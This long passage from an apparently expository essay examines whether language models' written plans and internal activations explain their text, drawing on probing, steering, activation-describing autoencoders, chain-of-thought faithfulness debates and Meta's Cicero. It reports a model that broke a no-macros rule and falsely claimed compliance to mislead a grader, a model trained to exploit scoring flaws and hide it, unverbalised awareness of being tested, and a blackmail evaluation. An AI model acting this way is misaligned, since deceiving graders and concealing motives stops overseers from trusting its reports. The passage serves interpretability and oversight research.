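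This has the same structure as a planner and a writer, with a human intention in place of the plan $z$. The training data contains only $U$, but the intention affects the whole document, so a model can predict later words better if it infers the intention from earlier ones. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe.

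Andreas makes two claims about current models:

- **C1:** while predicting text, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author.
- **C2:** these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says.

An inspector needs both claims to be true. If only C1 holds, the activations show what the model inferred about an author, but not why the model wrote what it did.

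The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The octopus could work out that B usually tries to cheer A up, and reply accordingly, without learning what a coconut is. An internal state that encoded "cheer A up" would help explain why it wrote "great job". Andreas says that models have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's motion-planning software has them, and doesn't claim that models are like people.

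People often know what they want to say before they start writing, but a language model begins without a commitment to any set of beliefs. Each sampled token adds information about the supposed author. In the rutabaga example, the author becomes a believer in sentient vegetables when the program happens to draw "sentient". There may be no earlier intention behind that word.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

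Andreas tested his claims on an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, equally likely to be any of the three types, who lists ten statements they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without author labels.

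The trained network mostly kept the author types distinct. Of the articles it wrote, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. Andreas then trained a simple classifier to predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The classifier was right for 98% of new articles, which supports C1.

That is probably about as high as the score could go. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, a type O author has a $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$ chance of drawing the first five statements from a single set and looking exactly like an A or a B. Since a third of authors are type O, even the best possible guesser would be wrong in 1 case out of 48, or about 2%.

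To test C2, the claim that a model's representation of an author affects the text it produces, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average of its states on type A articles. The network then produced type A text 89% of the time and type O text the rest of the time. So it had learned a hidden fact about authors from text alone, and changing its representation of that fact changed what it wrote.

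This experiment shows that text can contain enough information for a network to infer a hidden property of its author, at least when the property is this simple. The experiment was designed so that the author's type explains almost everything in an article. The type has only three possible values, and Andreas knew what they were, so he knew what to train his classifier to find. Unlike real authors, these authors have no purposes and only list beliefs. Their statements don't describe a world outside the encyclopedia, so the experiment can't test Bender and Koller's claim about connecting words to things.

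Andreas also reviews experiments on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and forcing that unit to an extreme value made the network generate a glowing or a hostile review. Li and colleagues (2021) studied models processing text adventures and laboratory instructions, and recovered facts about the objects from the activations with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the text only implied. After they edited a beaker's representation to mark it as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Andreas calls these results narrow slices of belief and intention that are useful for specific tasks, which seems right.

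### Intent that a model represents but doesn't act on

More recent evidence covers newer models and a less obvious kind of intent. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shows a chatbot something they made and wants either praise or criticism. Both versions of a message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in the sentence before, where the sender either says they're proud of the object or asks to hear its flaws. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent.

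Kwon recorded each model's activations just before it began its reply, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, to tell the two intents apart. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on messages that used the eighth, so memorising words couldn't help. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than chance. In the smallest Qwen model, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24.

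It reached 100% on all six models, which came from four developers. It also scored 99% on versions of two of them that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Those versions had learned only by predicting text, so the result is evidence against the strong form of Bender and Koller's claim.

In a harder test, the sender never states a preference and mentions only that the object is a present for their mother or is going into a portfolio. The probe scored between 87% and 95%. Counting words scored 65%, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from vocabulary.

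Kwon then checked whether the replies respected the wish for praise by offering no unsolicited feedback. The second column shows the results after steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer while the model writes.

| Model | Replies that respected the wish (%) | With steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
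| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

Three of the models offered unwanted feedback in 35% to 43% of replies, although the probe could read the sender's wish from their activations every time. So C1 held for all six models, but C2 held only weakly for three of them. This clearly illustrates the main objection to reading activations, that a model need not use the information a probe finds there.

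The steering results are harder to interpret. Steering along the average difference between the two intents didn't work, so Kwon used a probe at a different layer instead, which he found by trying many. At the strength that fixed the replies, steering also removed criticism that senders had explicitly requested. The share of requested feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama.

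Kwon takes this to mean that the represented intent overrode the request. He points out that the steering direction is almost perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, but the steering may still mostly suppress feedback. For another pair of intents, wanting sympathy and wanting a solution, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one did, which Kwon reports as a null result. The evidence that these models represent the sender's intent is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how that representation affects their replies.

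Kwon's probe also detects the sender's intent, not the model's own. This is information about the context that a person could get by reading the message, so it is useful mainly for diagnosing errors. In the kettle example, the transcript couldn't show whether the model had failed to register the photograph rule or had given it too little weight. If a probe found the rule as clearly in the 14 bad runs as in the 86 good ones, the model had probably registered it.

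### Choosing a word in advance

Experiments on rhyme come closer to showing that a model forms its own plan. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in the activations at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Altering this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

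Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this into a general test. They argue that finding a future word in the activations isn't enough to show planning. A program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict several steps ahead, and a probe could probably do it, but the program isn't planning anything. They require a representation of the future word that does two things:

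- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write that word later.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and without that representation it may fail to write "Austin" two words later. But the next word, "is", would follow whatever the capital was, so the model probably isn't choosing "is" in order to reach "Austin".

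In one simple test, researchers gave Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Every model was good at producing "a", the more common article. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

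They then used tools that break down a network's activations into features, each ideally responding to one concept. In sentences that needed "an", they found features for words like "accountant" that were already active before the article. Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The models seem to use "a" by default and need the planned word only to switch to "an".

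Rhymes require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen models did much less of it here. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines for couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were doing some forward planning. The words before the rhyme changed too, but a steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words. Mostly, the model retrieved the rhyming sound from the previous line when it neared the end of the current one.

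Planning did increase with model size in these experiments, and the Qwen models are small by current standards, so larger models may plan further ahead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. They found signs of "rabbit" at the end of the first line and could redirect the rhyme to "mouse" or "house". The redirection worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

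Even the successful cases involve planning only one word, one line ahead. They don't show that a model's activations contain an ordered plan with several points. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models learn planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes, so someone inspecting a model can't expect to find every plan in the same place. They have a safety reason for looking, because a model with an unwritten plan could pursue a goal that people reading its output would miss.

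### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only what someone has already thought to look for, and training it requires labelled examples. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train a model to answer questions about another model's activations. They start with an instruction and a message, such as "Imagine you are a pirate" and "What color is the sky?", and record the activations as the target model reads them. OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about how a model with that instruction would behave ("How will the assistant speak?", "Like a pirate"). A copy of the target model, called the decoder, learns to answer these questions when it receives the activations in place of ordinary words. In part of the training data, they withhold the activations from the instruction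 itself, so the decoder has to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations from the message. The full training set has 16,732 examples.

The decoder could answer kinds of questions that weren't in its training data. Given activations from a phrase about LeBron James, for example, it answered questions like which sport he plays. Over six sets of such questions it averaged 70%, compared with 38% for probes trained separately on each set.

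In another test, a hidden instruction told a model to pretend to be a particular scientist. The decoder received only the activations from the user's message, while GPT-4 could read the whole conversation. The decoder still identified the scientist more often, by 18.7 percentage points. In one example, the model calls itself a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the activations could show which one it was. This supports the view that activations contain information that the text leaves out. But the operator who wrote the hidden instruction already knows which scientist it names, so a harder test would be to recover information that nobody put in the prompt.

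Pan and colleagues used o1-preview to write the example replies in their training data because the target model didn't always obey the instructions. The decoder therefore learned to describe what an obedient model would do. If the target represents an instruction and then ignores it, as three of Kwon's models often ignored the sender's wish, the decoder could well report behaviour that never happens.

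Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for labels. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $V(h)$, and the second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h)) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the model that does the reconstruction. They measure quality as

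$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

This is 0 if the description is no more useful than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. But the formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early attempts, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while the score kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the describing model for drifting too far during the main training.

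The autoencoder's descriptions can include intentions that the model doesn't write down. In one case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and included a line claiming that it hadn't. It didn't explain why. According to the autoencoder's description, the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it.

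### How researchers check the descriptions

Fluent descriptions like this one deserve suspicion, because readers tend to assume that a sensible sentence about a model's motives reports a real motive. The octopus fooled A in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many errors in the descriptions, which often mention names, quotations or events that don't appear in the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

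Because the researchers have the original text, they can count such mistakes. They found that general statements about the topic are right more often than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Both findings come entirely from claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so it's hard to know whether the findings apply to them.

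They also checked whether the describing model's wording contained a hidden code that only its partner could decode. If it did, paraphrasing a description should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

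The most direct way to test whether a description names something the model uses is to edit it. The researchers rewrite part of the description, reconstruct an activation from both versions, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. This is how they changed "rabbit" to "mouse". One objection is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", which might simply have made that word more likely.

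Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations at a single token to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice, but the case is small and artificial, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

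Sometimes evidence from outside the model confirms a description. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. Long before the reply began, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak cues that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

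For other claims no such confirmation exists, and the researchers have to test whether the descriptions change as they should. To find out whether Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested when it doesn't say so, they applied the autoencoder to 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In all eleven evaluations where the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. The measure therefore tracks something related to being tested. It can also miss cases. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, it found fewer signs of suspicion than appeared in the model's own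 text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden motive was already known. Earlier researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Auditing agents that could use the autoencoder identified the motive without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases of the model but never the motive behind them. An auditor who didn't already know the motive wouldn't know that they had examined the wrong layer.

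Another recent method, the Jacobian lens, looks only for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), and they call this set of representations the J-space. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the method finds these concepts by measuring the average causal effect of an activation on later outputs across many contexts. Measuring effects on output partly answers the objection that a model need not use the information a probe can find. However, an effect averaged over many contexts could still be absent in the case an inspector cares about.

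Anthropic reports that the J-space carries the intermediate steps in some reasoning tasks. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can give its capital, its currency or its continent. But most of what a model does, including fluent speech, grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally and lost only its more complex abilities. If this is right, much of a model's ordinary text may have no statable intent behind it, and a description that supplied one would then be misleading.

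## The case that a written plan is only more text

A written plan, like a sentence that describes activations, can mislead by giving a reason that played no part in producing the text. Some researchers therefore doubt that plans explain anything. Their best-known papers are about chains of thought, but most of the reasoning applies to any plan a language model writes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain of thought "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. They were objecting to papers that treat chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did this, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object even to calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking" and prefer "intermediate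 tokens", meaning whatever a model outputs before its answer.

Applied to plans, the sceptics' argument has three premises:

1. The planner is as opaque as the model whose text it should explain.
2. The writer sees the context as well as the plan, so it can reach the same text without using the plan.
3. People read the plan in its ordinary sense, and nothing in the system enforces that sense.

If all three hold, someone who has read the plan knows more about what the system wrote, but not about why.

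### The plan needs an explanation too

Suppose an inspector asks why the shop's model promised a refund, and the log shows the plan "refund now". The inspector will then want to know why the planner chose that plan. If the planner is a language model, it drew $z$ from $p(z \mid c)$ much as an ordinary model draws $x$ from $p(x \mid c)$, so the inspector faces the original question again. Adding a planner for the planner gives

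$$z_2 \sim p(z_2 \mid c), \qquad z_1 \sim p(z_1 \mid c, z_2), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid c, z_1),$$

and now nothing explains $z_2$. This is a regress, because however many planners someone adds, the top one has no plan above it.

MIRI accepted this limit in its own project. It left open how the model would produce its visible thoughts, and it called the project's aim less ambitious than looking directly inside a network. MIRI also said that Circuits, a research programme that does look inside networks, deserves as much money as it can productively spend.

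The regress shows that a plan can't be a complete explanation, not that it explains nothing. A mechanic who traces a breakdown to a flat battery has learned something useful before finding out why the battery went flat. The regress also stops if a person or a search program, rather than a language model, writes the plan.

The regress is a stronger objection to the claim that plans are faithful. If a "refund now" plan leaves out the threat of a review, as in the kettle example, the writer can follow it perfectly and the log will still contain the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish causal chains of thought from faithful ones. A chain is causal if changing its steps would change the answer. To be faithful, it must also include the relevant steps of the model's internal process.

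### Reaching the text without the plan

The second premise is that a model might not use the steps it writes to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The model may write out the correct steps (the product is 6, the sum is 5) and answer yes. But if it says yes to every question about primes, the steps did not affect its answer.

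A model that ignores its plan is easy to catch when its text doesn't match the plan, but much harder to notice when the text happens to match. *Learning to Plan and Realize Separately for Open-Ended Dialogue Systems* (2020) lists "Ignored Plan" among its system's typical errors. In one easily caught case, the plan called for a reply about finding a billing date, and the system wrote "Okay, thanks!"

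Training can easily produce such a writer, because it rewards the model for predicting the text, whichever input the model uses to do so. With $X$, $Z$ and $C$ standing for the text, plan and context in the training data, the most that reading the plan can improve an ideal writer's average score is

$$I(X; Z \mid C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid c, z)}{p(x \mid c)}\right].$$

The conditional mutual information between the plan and the text measures how much the plan helps predict the text once the context is known. If the context determines the plan, this quantity is zero, and training does not reward the model writing the text for using the plan.

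If a plan specifies something the context leaves open, a model that ignores the plan will predict the text less well. In MIRI's example story, nothing in the text so far indicates that the shout came from Morven, so a model that ignored the thoughts would predict the next passage badly. The bypass argument is therefore strongest for plans that anyone could have guessed from the context, and much weaker for plans that specify one of many reasonable options.

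### A writer that always agrees with its plan and never uses it

Suppose the shop trains its system on 10,000 complaints, 6,000 of which include a photograph. The planner applies the shop's rule without error. It writes "refund now" if there is a photograph and "ask for a photograph" if there isn't, and the replies in the training data always match the plan. The writer learns to check the customer's message for a photograph and to ignore the plan.

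If all 10,000 replies agree with their plans, plan adherence is 100%. If an experimenter then replaces every plan with its opposite but keeps the messages the same, and no reply changes, plan dependence is zero.

The table compares this writer with two others trained on the same complaints.

| What the writer uses | Replies that agree with the original plan (%) | Replies that switch when the plan is reversed (%) |
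|---|---|---|
| Only the message | 100 | 0 |
| The plan 30% of the time, otherwise the message | 100 | 30 |
| Only the plan | 100 | 100 |

Checking more logs would not distinguish these three writers. The logs contain only pairs $(c, h(c))$, where $h(c)$ is the plan that the planner writes for context $c$, and all three writers behave identically on those pairs. They differ only when a context is paired with some other plan, which happens only if someone arranges it.

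The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal intervention describes how to arrange it. As *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) summarises the method, the experimenter "clamps" one variable to a chosen value and cuts the causal links that lead into it. Here that means setting the plan without regard to the message. Observing the logs gives

$$p(x \mid z) = \sum_c p(c \mid z)\, p(x \mid c, z),$$

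while setting the plan gives

$$p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z)) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c, z).$$

Only the weights on the contexts differ. In the logs, every complaint with the plan "refund now" includes a photograph, so the writer that uses only the message gives refunds in 100% of those cases and in 0% of the others. The plan seems to control everything. When the experimenter sets the plan, 60% of complaints include a photograph whichever plan they get, so this writer gives refunds 60% of the time under both plans. The difference between the two rates is the plan dependence:

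$$D = p(\text{refund} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{refund now})) - p(\text{refund} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{ask for a photograph})).$$

The difference is 0 for the writer that uses only the message, 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.3 for the mixed writer, and 1 for the writer that uses only the plan.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a similar test on image generators. It edits one field of the plan, keeps the generator and its random seed fixed, and measures how much more often the image shows the new value than it did under the original plan. In one comparison with identical plan sentences, one generator's images went back to what they showed when the plan specified nothing, as expected if its text encoder couldn't process those sentences. A second generator, built to handle long contexts, didn't have this problem. Whether even a perfectly worded plan has any effect can therefore depend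 on how it reaches the writer.

Edited pairs of context and plan should resemble the pairs seen in training, but none will if context and plan always agreed in training. Barez and colleagues warn of the same problem with rewritten reasoning steps. It's safer to run the test on contexts for which the planner itself sometimes chooses different plans.

How much a model's actions depend on its written reasoning can also vary within a single model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added a sentence to an agent's reasoning claiming that its second-choice action was correct. The sentence had less effect when the agent was already more confident in its first choice (rank correlation −0.42 over 201 cases). Much of this correlation reflected how far along the reasoning was, but a weaker one remained after controlling for that. An average measure of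 dependence could therefore hide many cases in which the agent had already settled on its decision.

### Coding agents that follow a missing plan

Something similar to the invented example happens with programming agents. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. The standard instructions tell the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. Strictly speaking, these instructions are part of the context, but the same questions arise about whether the agent follows them and whether its behavior depends on them.

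Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, followed the steps in order more consistently than the three other models. When the researchers deleted the plan, it still followed the same steps in the same order in most attempts. When they told it to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. Much of its adherence to the plan therefore came from habits it had learned in training.

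The two DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely, yet deleting it lowered their success rates more, especially for DeepSeek-R1. So a plan can have a large effect on the success of a model that doesn't follow it well, and ranking these models by adherence alone would almost reverse their order by how much they needed the plan.

### Nothing enforces the ordinary meaning

The third premise is that even if the writer depends on the plan, it need not use the words as a reader would. In principle, a writer could learn to treat "ask for a photograph" as an instruction to refund, and "refund" as an instruction to ask for a photograph. Every edit to the plan would then change the reply, so the text would depend completely on the plan, but the plan would mislead everyone who read it.

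Kambhampati and colleagues argue that reasoning models are usually trained without any check on their intermediate steps. A program checks only the final answer, and training makes the whole sequence that led to a correct answer more likely. Any meaning that people find in the steps may be a "fortuitous coincidence", since the model learned from text in which people explained their reasoning.

Their main evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, solved it, and the path. For some models, the researchers replaced the record with one from a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped records were about as accurate as those trained on correct ones, and accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the records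 matters more than their meaning. A swapped record describes the search of a different maze, so reading it would not show how the model solved the maze it was given.

This is strong evidence that a model can benefit from writing text that is false if read literally. But these models were trained only on mazes and were never rewarded for using the record's meaning. PlanGen's second training stage does reward the writer for following its plan. Further training for other goals might still cause semantic drift, where a model's words move away from their usual meaning.

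Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens needn't have an interpretable meaning, not that they never do. This weaker claim is enough to support their practical conclusion that people should verify the answer instead of trusting it because the reasoning looks sensible.

### Replies to the sceptics

A plan can be useful without being an explanation. Suppose the shop's plan includes a field for whether to refund, and a payment program acts on that field regardless of what the model was doing when it filled it in. If the reply promises a refund and the field is set to no, a checker can stop the reply before the customer sees it. This check only compares the plan with the text, so it works even if the model writing the reply ignores the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues accept something similar for calls to external tools, which they treat as commitments to the outside world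 that the receiving tools must be able to interpret.

An inspector can use a commitment like this to see whether the system kept to its plan, but not whether the plan was good or what led to it. That may be enough for an operator who mainly wants to stop forbidden promises.

A different reply targets the bypass by restricting what the writer can see. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a system in which each action can use only the facts named in its precondition:

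$$C_a = \{\,C(f) \mid f \in \mathrm{Pre}_a\,\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Pre}_a$ is the set of facts that action $a$ requires, and $C(f)$ is the value of fact $f$ in the context. The restriction is meant to improve reliability, by analogy with programmers who avoid global variables, but it would also force a writer to use its plan. If the writer cannot see whether there is a photograph, the best it can do without the plan is to always refund, which is right 60% of the time. Training would then strongly favour reading the plan.

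The drawback is that the plan must now be complete and correct, which is why Narayan and colleagues rejected a pipeline of this kind. Hiding part of the context from the writer may also fail if the rest reveals it, for example if customers who attach a photograph usually write "see attached". Restricting the writer does not address the regress either, because the planner still reads the whole message.

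Others reply that sceptics ask too much of an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything a network computes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. Barez and colleagues themselves discuss the view that on hard problems the written steps are part of the computation, because models often fail without them. If so, a model can't solve those problems without using its plan. They suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

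### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of explicit plans, researchers who read activations, and sceptics disagree about four questions that experiments can address:

1. **Does the text follow the plan?** Supporters expect the text to match the plan and to change when someone edits it. Sceptics expect the match too, but predict that edits will have little effect wherever the context is enough to produce the text.
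2. **Does the plan state what produced the text?** Supporters hope so, at least when the model writes the plan first. Sceptics think a plan can leave out the real reason even if the writer follows it exactly, and researchers who read activations expect to find some of the missing reasons there.
3. **Does the plan keep its ordinary meaning?** Explicit plans are useful to readers only if "ask for a photograph" continues to mean that as training goes on. Sceptics see nothing that guarantees it unless the system checks the plan's meaning against something outside the model.
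4. **Does the plan help people?** A person with the plan should be able to predict the text, or find out what went wrong, better than someone who has only the context and the text. Sceptics worry that a plausible plan will instead make people more confident without making them more accurate.

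## Whether the text follows the plan

A blueprint describes only the summary that follows it. Cicero's plans are moves in a board game, so researchers can compare them with the messages it sent to other players and the moves it then made. Meta published detailed measurements of the program in 2022. Outside researchers have since examined its games and disagree about what they show.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 "supply centres". Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. One player's units can support another's, so allies can take ground that neither could take alone, but agreements aren't binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report entering Cicero anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and the human players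 averaged 12.4%.

### From moves to messages

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent $z$ as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take, on this turn and the next few, if all talk stops once the recipient has read it. For example, an intent might be that England's fleet in the North Sea supports France's army from Belgium into Holland. This is closer to a plan than an intent, because it lists moves and leaves out the message's purpose.

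The training data consisted of 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people, and none of the messages were labeled with an intent. The simplest label would have been the orders the two players later submitted. But players lie, and later messages change their plans. If someone wrote "I'll leave Belgium alone" and then attacked it, the training example would have paired a plan to attack with a promise not to. A dialogue model trained on many such examples would learn to lie whenever its plan was hostile.

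Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a separate intent model to predict a player's orders from the conversation. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), they first removed the 5% of turns that looked least truthful. They identified these by estimating how likely each turn was to provoke a message like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one.

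The intent model then labelled every message. Its input included the conversation only up to that message, followed by invented lines in which both players say "I've entered those orders", so that it would treat the message as agreed. On a small set of messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, its orders matched theirs 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, learned to produce each message from its label, the earlier conversation and the state of the game.

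During play there is no finished message to label, so a planner supplies the intent. It predicts what the other players will do, then picks Cicero's orders by computing

$$\arg\max_a \; u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a).$$

Here $u(a)$ is how well Cicero is expected to do with the orders $a$, $\tau(a)$ is how likely a person would be to play them after the same conversation, and $\lambda$ is 0.003. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller $\lambda$ for Cicero's own choice than for its predictions about others, so Cicero is freer to depart from what its conversations suggest than it predicts other players will be. For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner picks the orders that help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly play.

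Cicero's dialogue model generates several messages from the intent, and a series of filters discards the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense. An intent filter rejects messages that make the planned orders seem less likely, and a value filter rejects messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, for instance by warning a country about an attack.

### How much the intents helped

Two of the paper's authors, both expert players, picked 126 interesting situations from human games. They rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the writer without knowing which version had written each one.

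| Writer | Consistent with the plan (%) | Consistent with the game state (%) | Notably high quality (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76.19 | 61.90 | 20.64 | 8.02 |
| With game state | 83.33 | 84.13 | 29.37 | 7.94 |
| With game state and intent | 92.86 | 87.30 | 37.30 | 7.70 |

The version that saw neither the plan nor the board still agreed with the plan 76% of the time. A message like "ok" fits almost any plan, and the conversation often makes the next move obvious, so an adherence score means little without such a baseline. Adding the intent to a writer that already saw the board cut the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to 9. That is a substantial improvement, but the sample is small, and if the two sets of messages are treated as independent samples, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 percentage points. Adding the intent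 changed consistency with the game state by only four messages, which could easily be chance.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people actually wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(x_k \mid c, x_1 \ldots x_{k-1})\Big),$$

with the intent added to the context for the writer that receives one. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. The fall from 7.94 to 7.70 raises the average log-probability per token by $\ln(7.94/7.70) \approx 0.031$. Over a message of 20 tokens, this makes the human's actual words nearly twice as probable. By the same calculation, showing the writer the board helped only a third as much.

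However, the intent model had read each message before it produced the label. Any label that added information about the message beyond what the context gave would have lowered perplexity, whatever the sender was thinking. Even a label that just copied the message's third word would have done so if that word was hard to guess in advance. So the drop in perplexity shows that the writer learned to use its labels, but it isn't evidence that the human players had planned those moves before writing.

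The ratings don't have this problem, because the writer received the intent before producing the message. But they depend on the planner's intents resembling the training labels. When the intents resemble those labels, deriving the labels from the text is an advantage, because the label and the message nearly always agreed in training, which encouraged the writer to rely on the label.

Bakhtin and colleagues also give an example in which they change Cicero's intent but not the position. Cicero plays England, and its messages to France and Germany differ under each of three intents. When it intends to move into Norway and the Barents Sea, which threatens Russia, it tells Germany about both moves. It tells Russia only that it may put an army in Norway, and asks whether that is a problem. Russia gets exactly the same message when England intends to help France into Belgium and makes no move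 to the Barents Sea. So the text depends on the plan, but someone who saw only the message to Russia couldn't tell the hostile plan from the milder one, and the message would count as consistent with either.

### Messages that departed from their intents

The intent filter was meant to catch messages that contradicted the plan. On a test set of 1,013 expert-labelled messages, it caught 65% of the contradictions and removed 24% of all messages. If about 7% of the test messages contradicted the plan, as in the 126 rated situations, roughly 3% of the messages that got through would still contradict it, and about four in five of the removed messages would have been consistent with it. These estimates are rough because the raters chose the 126 situations for being interesting.

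In an example from Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then contradicted its own request.

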